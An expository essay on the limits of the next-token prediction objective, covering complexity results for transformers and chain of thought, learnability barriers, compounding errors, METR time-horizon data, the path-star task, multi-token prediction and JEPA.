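In ordinary training text, the incentive to learn factoring would be minute. Suppose a corpus of 10¹³ tokens contains 1,000 lines with 2,048-bit products, and that a model's average loss is 2 bits per token. Then

- perfect factoring would save about 1,000 × 1,000 = 10⁶ bits;
- the total loss on the corpus is about 2 × 10¹³ bits;
- the saving is therefore one part in 20 million.

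A word that makes up 5% of the text occurs 5 × 10¹¹ times. Predicting it two millionths of a bit better each time would lower the model's total loss as much as breaking RSA on all 1,000 lines. This illustrates Kulveit's point that training puts a network's limited capacity where it lowers the loss most.

If the same lines appeared repeatedly, the network could also memorise them. The 1,000 primes take up about a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. Storing them would lower the training loss as much as a factoring method would, but it would not help the network factor a new product.

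With a larger list, learning to factor would lower the loss more, but training would still need a way to get from no ability to full ability. Training changes a network in small steps, each of which should lower the loss a little. If half of a factoring method does not help the network predict the prime, learning that half does not lower the loss, so training does not favor it.

### Passwords and an encrypted game

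Yudkowsky's other example uses a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length string and is easy to compute but hard to reverse. If a web page lists each hash before the text that produced it, a predictor has to reverse the function to predict the text, whereas the writer only had to compute the hash.

The difficulty depends on the number of possible texts. Suppose someone chose a password at random from 2⁴⁰ (about 10¹²) possibilities. A predictor that cannot reverse the hash has a loss of 40 bits on the password. A program can find the password by hashing each possibility until one matches, and a computer can easily run 10¹² trials.

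A model with a trillion parameters could not compute all 10¹² hashes in one forward pass. By the rule of thumb that Finzi and colleagues use, a model with N parameters performs about 2N arithmetic operations per token, so this one would perform about 2 × 10¹². Even if each hash took only 1,000 operations, the full search would take 10¹⁵, as many as 500 forward passes.

Searching for a random 256-bit input that produced a given hash could take about 10⁷⁷ trials. A machine that tested 10¹⁸ inputs per second would need more than 10⁵¹ years. An ideal predictor could still do the search, but it might not be certain of the answer because several inputs can have the same hash. If the hash function also outputs 256 bits and behaves like a random function, the ideal predictor's average loss is about 0.8 bits, compared with 256 bits for a predictor that can only guess.

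Such a large gap shows how difficult perfect prediction is, but we can infer little from it about any real system. Christiano illustrated this with a variant of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, encrypted with RSA. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is much harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. Yet a program that ignores the encrypted message and plays at random wins a third of its games. We would learn nothing about that program's ability from the fact that it was trained on an extremely hard task.

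Unless the encryption mixes random data into each message, a player could also cheat by encrypting "rock", "paper" and "scissors" with the opponent's public key and seeing which result matches the opponent's encrypted move. As with the password, a secret drawn from a short list is easy to find by trying every option.

### The ideal predictor

"A predictor could break this key" may mean that such a predictor exists mathematically, that training on ordinary text would produce one, or that one could run in a feasible amount of time. Yudkowsky's examples mostly concern the first claim, which is the easiest to establish.

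Solomonoff's predictor shows how. In the form that Chedid gives, the weight of a text x is

M(x) = Σ_{p ∈ Pₓ} 2^(−|p|),

and the predictor's weight for a continuation y is

M(y | x) = M(xy) / M(x).

Here Pₓ is the set of bit strings p that make a fixed universal computer produce output beginning with x, excluding any string that would still do so with bits removed from its end, and |p| is the length of p in bits. M(x) is therefore the probability that the computer's output would begin with x if someone chose each input bit by tossing a fair coin.

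Now suppose that k bits are enough to write a program that uses random bits to choose two primes, prints their product and then the primes, and repeats. A random input begins with this program with probability 2^(−k). If μ(x) is the true probability of the list x, then M(x) is at least 2^(−k) × μ(x), and so

log₂ (μ(x) / M(x)) ≤ k.

The left-hand side is the predictor's total excess loss compared with a predictor given the program that generates the list. If that program is 10,000 bits long, the excess can never exceed 10,000 bits, however long the list becomes. A predictor that cannot factor accumulates that much excess loss in about ten lines, so Solomonoff's predictor must start to give the right primes very early in the list.

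The program in this argument is short and fast, because it chooses the primes before it multiplies them. Prediction is slow because the predictor has to work backwards from the product, comparing all the random choices that could have led to it, which amounts to trying every pair of primes.

Solomonoff's predictor is also incomputable, although running more and more programs gives ever better lower estimates of M(x). Factoring doesn't require an incomputable predictor, since a program that tries every possible divisor will eventually succeed. A predictor that factors 2,048-bit numbers therefore exists and could be an ordinary program, but one that tries every divisor would take far too long to run.

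Finzi and colleagues defined a version of the ideal for observers with limited time. Among all the programs P that can assign probabilities to a body of data X within a time limit, they take the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ (1 / P(X))].

The first term, called epiplexity, is the length of the program and measures how much structure the observer can find in the data. The second is the expected loss that remains, which looks like randomness to that observer.

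A pseudorandom generator expands a short random seed into a long string that looks random. If a 256-bit seed produces a million bits, an ideal predictor that knows the generator has a total loss of at most 256 bits. If the generator is secure, every polynomial-time predictor has a loss of nearly a million bits, and the best one is hardly more complicated than a program for predicting coin tosses. A learner with limited computing power can therefore learn almost nothing from the string, even though it follows an exact rule.

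A learner with limited computing power can learn something from difficult text when partial progress is possible, as it is with chess games but not with a list of hashes. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games with the final position placed either before or after the moves. The models given the final position first had a higher loss but extracted more structure. They suggest that working back from the final position requires a deeper understanding of the board.

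### What one forward pass can compute

For transformers, researchers have proved limits on what a predictor can do in one forward pass. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, compared a transformer with a circuit made of threshold gates. A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and gives 1 if the count reaches a set value. Their argument has four main steps:

1. The transformer has a fixed number of layers, however long its input is.
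2. Within a layer, all positions do their work at the same time. Each one takes a weighted average of numbers from other positions and applies a small calculation to the result.
3. The numbers are short. If the input has n tokens, they have at most a constant times log n bits.
4. Threshold gates can therefore do all the work of one layer in a fixed number of stages, using a number of gates that grows only polynomially with n. A fixed number of layers still needs only a fixed number of stages.

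The problems that such circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal proved their result for uniform circuits, meaning that one simple program can produce the circuit for every input length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) proves that the limit still applies at precision far beyond what is practical.

TC⁰ includes multiplication and division of long numbers, so a single pass could in principle divide a 2,048-bit product by a prime it had already read. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, no single pass can solve every system of linear equations or decide whether an arbitrary grammar allows a given sentence. Under a similar assumption, a single pass also cannot solve satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true.

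These limits apply to exact solutions for inputs of unlimited length. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a large transformer may easily solve small cases of a problem that it cannot solve in general. The theorem therefore does not explain why the network in the prime experiment failed on ten-digit products. Every problem in TC⁰ has a polynomial-time solution, so if factoring has none, the theorem implies that no transformer of this kind can factor products of every length in a single pass.

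Developers can train transformers on enormous amounts of text because the network processes all positions at once. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that this parallelism also causes the limit, and that any equally parallel architecture may have a similar one.

### What a chain of thought adds

A chain of thought lets a transformer do more computation than a single pass allows. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that a transformer with a chain of thought can imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. Each token records one step of the machine. On the next pass, the transformer uses these records to work out the machine's current state and what is on its tapes, then writes the next step.

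For an input of length n and a chain of t(n) tokens, their main result is

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME*(t(n)² + n²).

TIME contains the problems that a Turing machine can solve in the given number of steps, up to a constant factor. The star means that logarithmic factors are also ignored. CoT contains the problems that a transformer can solve with a chain of thought of the given length. A transformer that generates t tokens can therefore do at least t steps of ordinary computation, but not much more than t² + n² steps.

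| Length of the chain | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| No chain | At most TC⁰ |
| About log n tokens | At most the problems that need only logarithmic memory |
| About n tokens | Among others, every pattern that a machine with fixed memory can recognise |
| A polynomial number of tokens | Exactly P |

The results on what a transformer *can* do rely on an idealised form of attention and slightly non-standard handling of the network's internal numbers. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that the theory also allows inputs of any length, whereas a real model can read only a fixed maximum, such as 256,000 tokens. An algorithm that took n³ steps on a 2,048-bit number would need a chain of about 8.6 billion tokens, more than 33,000 times that maximum. Merrill and Sabharwal themselves say that running a large transformer for a polynomial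 number of passes is probably intractable in practice.

The equivalence with P applies to factoring because someone can find a prime factor by asking a series of yes-or-no questions of the form "Does this number have a factor between 2 and k?" Each answer halves the remaining range, so about 1,000 questions are enough for a 1,024-bit prime. A transformer with a polynomially long chain of thought can therefore factor large numbers if and only if an ordinary polynomial-time algorithm can, so writing down its work gives it no advantage over other computers in breaking codes.

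### Learning a program from its steps

A predictor that can carry out an algorithm still has to learn it. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, proved that very simple linear predictors can learn algorithms if the training text contains the right intermediate steps. A linear predictor multiplies the numbers that represent the earlier tokens by fixed weights, adds the results to get a total for each possible next token, and picks the token with the highest total.

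Linear predictors are normally very weak and cannot even compute the XOR of two bits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. But Malach proved that a linear next-token predictor can efficiently learn to approximate any function that a Turing machine can compute in time T(n), provided it is trained on a suitable set of texts, each of a length polynomial in T(n).

The proof works by breaking the program into pieces small enough for a linear predictor. Any efficient program can be turned into a circuit of linear threshold gates, each of which adds up weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total is large enough. A linear predictor can imitate one gate each time it predicts a token. If the training text writes out the value of every gate in order, the predictor can learn each gate separately, using the earlier values as inputs. Any mistake could spoil the answer, so each step has to be very reliable.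 An error rate below one in 100,000 per step is enough to get a chain of 1,000 steps right 99% of the time.

Malach's main example is parity. Someone secretly chooses a subset of the positions in a string of n bits, and the task is to learn from examples whether a string has an odd number of 1s in those positions. A guess at the subset that is wrong about even one position gives the right answer on exactly half of all strings, so a nearly correct guess does no better than a coin toss. Learning methods like those used for neural networks need on the order of 2ⁿ steps, or about 10³⁰ for 100 bits.

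The problem becomes easy if the text includes about log n intermediate tokens. Suppose there are seven secret positions, and S of them contain a 1. The text could give three tokens, which are 1 if the condition is true and 0 if it is not:

- a: is S at least 4?
- b: is S − 4a at least 2?
- c: is S − 4a − 2b at least 1?

These tokens are the binary digits of S, so c is 1 exactly when S is odd. If S = 5, then a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1. Each question only compares a weighted sum with a threshold, which a linear predictor can learn to do, but it is far from able to compute c directly from the string.

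Malach defines the *length complexity* of a class of functions as the minimum number of intermediate tokens that a type of predictor needs to compute them. A more powerful predictor may need fewer tokens, but each step is then harder to learn. For example, computing the parity of n bits takes about n/k tokens if each token can be the parity of up to k earlier bits, but the computation needed to learn such steps grows exponentially with k.

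He also tested the idea by training a fairly simple network, with no attention layers, on fully worked multiplications of four-digit numbers. It gave exactly the right product for 96.9% of pairs it had not seen. GPT-4, which had not been trained on these worked examples, did so for 5.3%.

Malach concludes that if some computer program can achieve AGI, then training a simple next-token predictor on suitable data could in theory achieve it too. This is true, but the data would have to record the program's internal steps, and the obvious way to get such data is to run the program. The theorem shows that neither the next-token format nor a simple architecture prevents a predictor from learning such a program, but not that ordinary text contains the necessary steps.

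Ordinary text contains many of the steps involved in some skills. Textbooks show long division line by line, and programmers publish code with explanations. But the writer of Yudkowsky's list never factored anything, so the list contains no steps to copy. Someone could write out the steps of trying every divisor for a small number, but for a 2,048-bit product the text would be far too long to exist.

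### Functions that examples cannot teach

Without the steps, a function can be impossible to learn in practice even when a small network could compute it quickly. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity*, discuss a 1986 result by Goldreich and colleagues. If there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, then some functions have circuits of polynomial size, but no polynomial-time method, including neural network training, can learn them from examples of their inputs and outputs.

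A text that lists random numbers, each followed by its encrypted version under the same secret 256-bit key, illustrates the result. A network that stored the key could compute each encrypted version quickly and predict it with almost no loss. The key takes up far less space than one sentence of text, and the total reduction in loss grows with every line. But if the cipher is secure, no efficient training method can find the key or anything that would work in its place.

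This example has neither of the obstacles that make Yudkowsky's list of primes hard to learn from. The incentive can be made arbitrarily large, and the finished predictor would run quickly. Training would still fail, because finding the right parameters means breaking the cipher.

Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed in 1989 that even functions from a weak class can be this hard to learn. They proved that an efficient method for learning constant-depth threshold circuits could be used to break RSA. A single forward pass can compute only what circuits of this kind can compute. A function may therefore be simple enough for one pass to compute but still too hard to learn from its inputs and outputs.

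Results of this kind describe the hardest functions in a class, and many useful functions are much easier. Danhofer and colleagues mention staircase functions, which combine simple parts into more complicated ones. A network can lower its loss by learning the simple parts first, then build on them. Neural networks succeed at many real tasks, which suggests that those tasks have more of this structure than a cipher does. The theorem therefore shows that prediction cannot teach every efficiently computable function, but it leaves open which abilities ordinary text can teach.

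### Finding a proof and checking one

Like factoring, proving a theorem means searching for something that is much easier to check than to find. In a formal proof, every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a program can check the proof one line at a time. But if finding the proof means choosing among 50 reasonable options at each of 100 steps, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ possible sequences.

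With unlimited computation, a predictor could check every possible proof in order of length and eventually settle any conjecture that can be proved or disproved from the chosen axioms. Kurt Gödel showed that if those axioms are consistent, include basic arithmetic and can be listed by a computer, some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from them. The search would never end for those statements.

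Tom Shlomi, in a comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, described text that would require this kind of search. Each passage would describe a logical circuit, give an output, and then give an input that produces it. A good enough predictor of such passages would be an "NP-oracle", able to immediately solve any problem whose solutions are quick to check. It could find proofs, because one can build a circuit that checks whether its input is a valid proof of a given statement. Given a description of that circuit and the output "valid", the predictor would supply the proof.

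Shlomi did not expect this of a future "GPT-9". He blamed the limits of training and of any physically possible architecture, not the loss function. If P differs from NP (the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time), no transformer with a polynomially long chain of thought can do this for every circuit.

Mathematical papers also use the difficult order, because they normally state a theorem before proving it. But a predictor can learn much more from them than from a list of products. A proof may run to thousands of tokens, and a predictor that understands some of the steps will have a lower loss than one that understands none. Proofs also include many of the intermediate steps, which Malach's theorem requires. They usually omit failed approaches, so they are better training for following a proof than for searching for one.

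Even if P differs from NP, any particular conjecture may have a proof that people or machines can find. Complexity theory classifies infinite families of problems by how the work of solving them grows with their size. A hard family can contain many easy members, and mathematicians have always proved theorems without a fast method that works for all of them. AI systems have also proved theorems without such a method, including several famous conjectures in 2026.

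When answers are easy to check, a model can also be useful even if it is usually wrong. If it produces a correct formal proof once in a million attempts, a person can run it a few million times and use a program to find the correct proof. A proposed factor of an RSA number is just as easy to check, but a blind guess has only about a one in 2¹⁰¹³ chance of being right.

A predictor's prospects on both kinds of problem depend on how far learning can raise its chance of success above that of a blind guess. Cryptographers choose problems for which, as far as they know, no efficient method raises that chance enough to matter. Nobody chose the open problems of mathematics to resist efficient methods, and ideas from earlier proofs often help with new proofs. It is hard to judge how much those ideas will help with a particular conjecture until someone has proved it.

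## What might the next-token objective fail to teach?

No known way of learning can break a good cipher, so a predictor's failure to break one doesn't count against next-token prediction in particular. Other objections concern things that people or simple programs do easily, such as planning a few steps ahead, decoding a simple cipher or learning from a little experience. When a language model fails at one of these, the cause could be its training objective, its architecture, its training data or the way people run it. Developers can change all of these except the objective and still have a next-token predictor.

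### Errors that accumulate

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that a model that writes one token at a time is bound to go wrong in a long text. Suppose each token has a probability e of being fatally wrong, independently of the others. The probability that a text of n tokens survives is then

P(no fatal error) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

With e = 0.01, a text of 100 tokens survives 37% of the time and one of 1,000 tokens 0.004% of the time.

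The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on strong assumptions. One is that a fatal error is equally likely at every token. In a computer program, most tokens follow almost automatically from the ones before, and the risk is concentrated in a few decisions. The formula also assumes that no mistake can be repaired. If a model corrected 99% of its fatal errors, the effective rate would fall from 0.01 to 0.0001, and about 90% of 1,000-token texts would end up free of fatal errors. Finally, Nagarajan and Bachmann state the argument for tasks with a single correct answer, whereas many different programs can do the same job.

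The formula also sets no maximum length. A text has an even chance of staying correct when n is about 0.69/e. At e = 0.01, that is 69 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph. A model with a tenth of the error rate can write ten times as much with the same chance of staying correct, so the achievable length depends on how low e can go.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures something close to this, using a method explained in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR estimates how long a human expert takes to complete each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

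From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled a little less than twice a year, as Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). It then rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If models failed at a constant rate per hour of human work, the rise from five hours to 12 would mean that this rate had fallen from about 13% to 6%. If a 12-hour task takes a model a million tokens, an even chance of success would require a fatal error rate below one in a million tokens, unless the model can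 repair its mistakes. Models that work as agents can do this by running their code, reading the error message and trying again.

The exact horizons are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's older tests had too few tasks that such a model would fail. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the fall in the error rate is better established than its present level.

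METR's data are also evidence against a constant error rate. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take people 2 minutes. If the error rate per minute were constant, a model that succeeded at 95% of the 2-minute tasks would succeed at only 46% of the 30-minute ones. Human minutes are an imperfect substitute for tokens, but the risk of failure evidently doesn't have to rise in proportion to a task's length.

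*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with figures on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. An extrapolation from METR's measurements had the best models of September 2026 succeeding 80% of the time on tasks 26.7 hours long. By Naam's comparison, the companies' figures come to only about 12 and 9 minutes. Some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, which would lower these figures. Even so, a gap that large suggests models fail far more often per hour in messy everyday work than on tasks with a clear test of success.

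None of these models was trained on prediction alone. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found the recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. METR's results on long tasks refute the claim that token-by-token generation must break down over such tasks, but they don't show how far prediction training alone would have lowered the error rate.

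Models do much better when they write out their reasoning before answering, partly because each extra token gives them more computation than a single forward pass allows. LeCun's formula implies the opposite, that a model should do worse the more it writes. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, found that the length of the tasks models can complete without writing a chain of thought had doubled only about once a year.

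The argument that errors compound is thus mainly a criticism of running a model without checking its output. Nagarajan and Bachmann also point out that if the model predicts each token well, a program around it can look for mistakes and go back. The objective is still partly responsible, because prediction training gives the network no practice at continuing text that contains its own mistakes. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) lists this gap, called exposure bias, among the known problems of the method. Human text does contain corrections that a model can learn from, such as forum threads in which programmers find a bug. Reinforcement learning gives the model practice on its own errors.

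### A path that next-token training failed to teach

Nagarajan and Bachmann looked for a simple task on which training would fail to produce an accurate predictor, a more serious failure than accumulating errors.

The task uses star-shaped graphs, in which several chains of randomly numbered nodes lead out from a start node. The prompt lists every link in shuffled order, then gives the start node and a goal at the end of one chain. The model has to write the path between them. Suppose the links are 7→31, 31→12, 12→66, 7→58, 58→24 and 24→90, the start is 7 and the goal is 90. The answer is 7, 58, 24, 90. The easy way to find it is to work backwards from 90, since only one link leads into each node, and then reverse the result.

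Standard training makes this method hard to learn. When the network predicts a token of the answer, its input includes all the correct tokens before it, a practice called teacher forcing. To predict 24, it can look up the link that begins with 58 and copy the other end, without locating the goal. Nagarajan and Bachmann call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer for cues. The shortcut works at every step except the first, where the network has to choose an arm.

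The shortcut can hide the failure behind a low loss. The experiments used 100 possible labels. In a path of five nodes, four come after the start, so guessing their labels blindly would give a loss of 4 × log₂ 100 = 26.6 bits. With two arms, a network that has learned only the shortcut has a loss of 1 bit, all on the first step, which is 96% lower even though the network hasn't learned to solve the problem.

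The remaining bit provides little guidance for training. To choose the right arm, the network must chain together several backward lookups, and one wrong lookup leads to an arbitrary node. If there were ten candidate operations for each of four lookups, only one of the 10,000 combinations might improve the prediction. Training on the later nodes of the path could have taught the network one lookup at a time, but it already predicts them with the shortcut, so they no longer help it learn the lookups.

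Nagarajan and Bachmann trained two kinds of transformer and Mamba, a network with a different architecture, on 200,000 graphs of one shape at a time, then tested each network on new graphs of the same shape. The table gives the percentage of paths that GPT-2 Large, a transformer OpenAI had already trained on ordinary text, got entirely right.

| Graph | Random choice of arm | Standard training | No answer tokens in the input | Path written backwards |
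|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 arms, 5 nodes per path | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 arms, 20 nodes per path | 50 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 arms, 5 nodes per path | 20 | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 arms, 5 nodes per path | 10 | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 arms, 5 nodes per path | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

With standard training, the network did no better than choosing an arm at random. The other networks failed in the same way, so the transformer architecture was not the cause. When the researchers supplied a first node on a randomly chosen arm, the networks nearly always followed that arm to its end, even if it led away from the goal. When they supplied the correct first node, a small transformer got the rest of a 40-node path right almost every time. The networks therefore failed at choosing the first node, rather than through errors that accumulated along the path.

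The fourth column shows a fix in which the researchers replaced the answer tokens in the input with identical dummy tokens. The network could no longer use the shortcut and had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. On the graphs it learned to solve, it first became accurate on the nodes nearest the goal, which suggests that it was working backwards. But the networks were hard to train this way. GPT-2 Large solved four of the six graph shapes tried, a smaller transformer solved only the easiest, and Mamba solved none.

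The last column complicates the case against the objective. A network trained to write the path from the goal to the start learns the task almost perfectly, though it still predicts one token at a time with the correct earlier tokens in its input. Next-token prediction can therefore teach this task if the text puts the steps in a helpful order. Nagarajan and Bachmann see no conflict with Malach's theorem about worked steps, because the backward path is the kind of working that the text would need to include before the first node.

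Other researchers have since found more ways to avoid the failure. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) reports that networks can learn the task with ordinary teacher forcing in other settings, and attributes part of the difficulty to how the task represents the graph. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) attributes the failure to excess supervision and gives several methods that let standard language models solve the task. In that account, the task is hard because it is so minimal that it gives the network no simpler versions of the problem to learn first.

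Log loss still favours the correct solution, since no network can reach the lowest possible loss without choosing the right arm. An ideal predictor would have no difficulty. The objection concerns what bounded networks learn from this objective when the text omits the working that led to an early decision. Nagarajan and Bachmann suspect that stories are like this. A writer may decide early on that the traitor is really a double agent but reveal it only near the end. A network could learn to make the ending fit the earlier chapters without learning to plan those chapters around the ending. The two did not test this. They had no formal proof and no results for very large models, and considered it unclear whether ordinary text causes the same failure.

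### Predicting several tokens at once

The repair belongs to a wider family of methods called multi-token prediction. In the usual design, described by Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025), in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, a shared network turns the text so far into an internal summary h, and k separate output layers each predict one of the next k tokens:

P(next k tokens | text) = P(t₁ | h) × P(t₂ | h) × … × P(tₖ | h).

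This formula doesn't let the second prediction depend on the first token chosen, as the product rule of probability does. Suppose a sentence is equally likely to continue with "New York" or "Los Angeles". The first output layer gives "New" and "Los" a probability of 0.5 each, and the second does the same for "York" and "Angeles". Multiplying these probabilities gives "New Angeles" a probability of 0.25. A next-token predictor avoids this because its input already includes "New" when it predicts "York".

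Developers can get some of the benefit without the drawback by using the extra output layers only in training. The additional targets push the shared network to compute information about later tokens, and the model can still write one token at a time. Wyatt and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3, a large language model from China, among the systems trained with multi-token prediction, so the method is not limited to experiments on small graphs.

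Next-token training already produces some lookahead. Wyatt and colleagues describe how researchers could predict tokens two or three places ahead from activity in the middle layers of GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters. But their survey attributes many weaknesses of language models to the next-token objective, including some that have other causes. For example, a model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" receives the word as tokens rather than letters, and predicting several of those tokens at once would not give it the spelling.

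Nagarajan returned to the subject in 2025 with Chen Henry Wu, Charles Ding and Aditi Raghunathan, in *Roll the dice and look before you leap*. The star task has one right answer, and they wanted to study open-ended tasks, which have many. They counted an output as creative if it was valid, absent from the training data and different from the model's other outputs. In one task, a model had to learn a network of family relations and write new groups of two siblings followed by their parent. The natural plan is to choose the parent first, although the parent comes last in the text.

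Models trained to predict several tokens together and diffusion models, which refine a whole passage over several rounds, both produced more original answers on such tasks than next-token models did. This is further evidence against the objective, although the tasks are small and artificial compared with writing or research. Language models usually get their variety from random draws at each token. In the same experiments, training a model with random strings in front of its prompts, then adding one when generating an answer, worked about as well and sometimes better. The string can let a model follow one idea from the start instead of making random choices at every token.

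### Answers that are improbable as text

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Anyone who knows the number can decode a message by the same mechanical steps, whether it is a common sentence or a strange one. But McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, found that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words and 13% when it was an improbable one.

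They had predicted this from the training objective. A system that developers trained to give high probability to likely text should lean towards likely text even when probability is irrelevant to the task. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks and found effects of this kind throughout. Some of GPT-4's results were:

| Task | What the researchers varied | Accuracy, more probable | Accuracy, less probable |
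|---|---|---:|---:|
| Decode a shift cipher | Answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a sequence of words | Answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Variant of the game | 42% | 23% |
| Encode by shifting 13 letters | Input | 21% | 11% |

Accuracy depended on how common the task was, as well as how common the answer was. Ciphers that shift each letter by 13 places are over a hundred times more common on the internet than ciphers that shift by 12, because people use them to hide spoilers and punchlines. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". It also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the wrong answer when it had to multiply by 7/5 and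 add 31.

Bayes' rule suggests why a predictor would behave like this. For two possible answers A and B,

P(A | cipher) / P(B | cipher) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(cipher | A) / P(cipher | B)].

A perfect decoder can rule out every answer but one, so it makes no difference how common each answer is as text. Suppose instead that the network decodes letters unreliably, and its evidence favours the correct sentence A over B by only 20 to 1. If B is a thousand times more common as text, the odds become 50 to 1 in favour of B. A person reading a smudged letter also guesses the more common word. Choosing B is good prediction for a system that cannot decode properly, but the ideal predictor can, so it would always choose A.

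Both the data and the network's limited ability therefore contribute. The objective also contributes, because it rewards a skill in proportion to how often that skill helps prediction. Few texts involve decoding a message whose letters have been shifted 12 places in the alphabet, so training does little to make the network reliable at it. With enough examples of every shift, the same objective would reward reliable decoding. McCoy and colleagues attribute a language model's character to its training task, training data and architecture together.

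The researchers also chose tasks on which they expected the models to do badly, so the percentages aren't typical of GPT-4's performance. GPT-4 was also not a pure next-token predictor, because it had further training after the prediction stage. The researchers left that training out of their analysis because they conjectured that the much longer prediction stage had shaped the model more.

In 2024 the same researchers repeated the tests on o1-preview, an OpenAI model that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answered. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks. But it was still more accurate, and used fewer reasoning tokens, when the answer was probable. Since o1-preview differed from GPT-4 both in its training and in how much it wrote before answering, the comparison can't show how much each difference contributed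 to the improvement. It does show that developers can start with a next-token predictor and reduce a weakness that comes from prediction training.

### Learning from less, and learning later

People learn from far less text than language models do. Someone who hears or reads 20,000 words a day for 20 years takes in 146 million words, or about 190 million tokens. Solar Open 2 trained on 12 trillion tokens, roughly 60,000 times as many.

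Driving offers a similar contrast. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, notes that its author passed a driving test after 50 supervised hours in Florida. Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the cars, because their mileage includes driving they did after becoming competent. The author had also spent years watching the world move, with a brain evolved for the job. Still, people clearly need much less practice.

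The next-token objective is probably not to blame for this inefficiency. Solomonoff's predictor has the same objective and, given unlimited computation, learns about as fast as anything could. The inefficiency of real models must therefore come largely from their architecture and optimizer, both of which developers could replace while keeping log loss. Another part of the complaint concerns the data, because even an efficient learner cannot learn from text what the text leaves out, and much of what a driver knows has never been written down.

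A related objection is that language models stop learning when training ends and developers fix the weights, which is why they scored zero for long-term storage in the ten-ability test of AGI. Yuan Cao, who left Google DeepMind to found Unreasonable Labs, told Transformer that fixed weights also keep a model from forming really new ideas, because it can only recombine what it has stored. His company's first demonstration is weak support for this. Its system suggested a scaly structure like a butterfly's wing for a sheet that had to be strong, flexible and light, but Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, suggested something similar when Transformer's writer and editor gave it the same problem.

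Keeping a model's weights fixed after training is a developer's choice, not a requirement of the next-token objective. A developer could keep training the model to lower its log loss on each day's new text, and Solomonoff's predictor never stops learning. In practice, this is difficult because neural networks tend to lose old skills when they train on new material. A company that serves millions of people would also have to decide whose conversations should change the shared weights. Any network that learns by adjusting its weights faces the same difficulties, whatever its objective.

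### Predicting something other than tokens

LeCun's proposed alternative changes what the network predicts. He said before leaving Meta that "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs", meaning large language models. His design is called the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder E, turns the visible part x of a scene into a list of numbers that represents it. A similar network E′ does the same for a hidden or future part y. A predictor F then tries to get from the first representation to the second, and training reduces the distance between them:

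loss = ‖F(E(x)) − E′(y)‖².

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) is designed to ignore details that it can't predict and has no use for. A model that predicts the pixels of a video has to account for every leaf on a windy day, while a JEPA can represent a swaying tree and leave out the leaves. Critics of language models worry about the same waste, since log loss makes a network use capacity on the exact wording of a sentence as well as its content.

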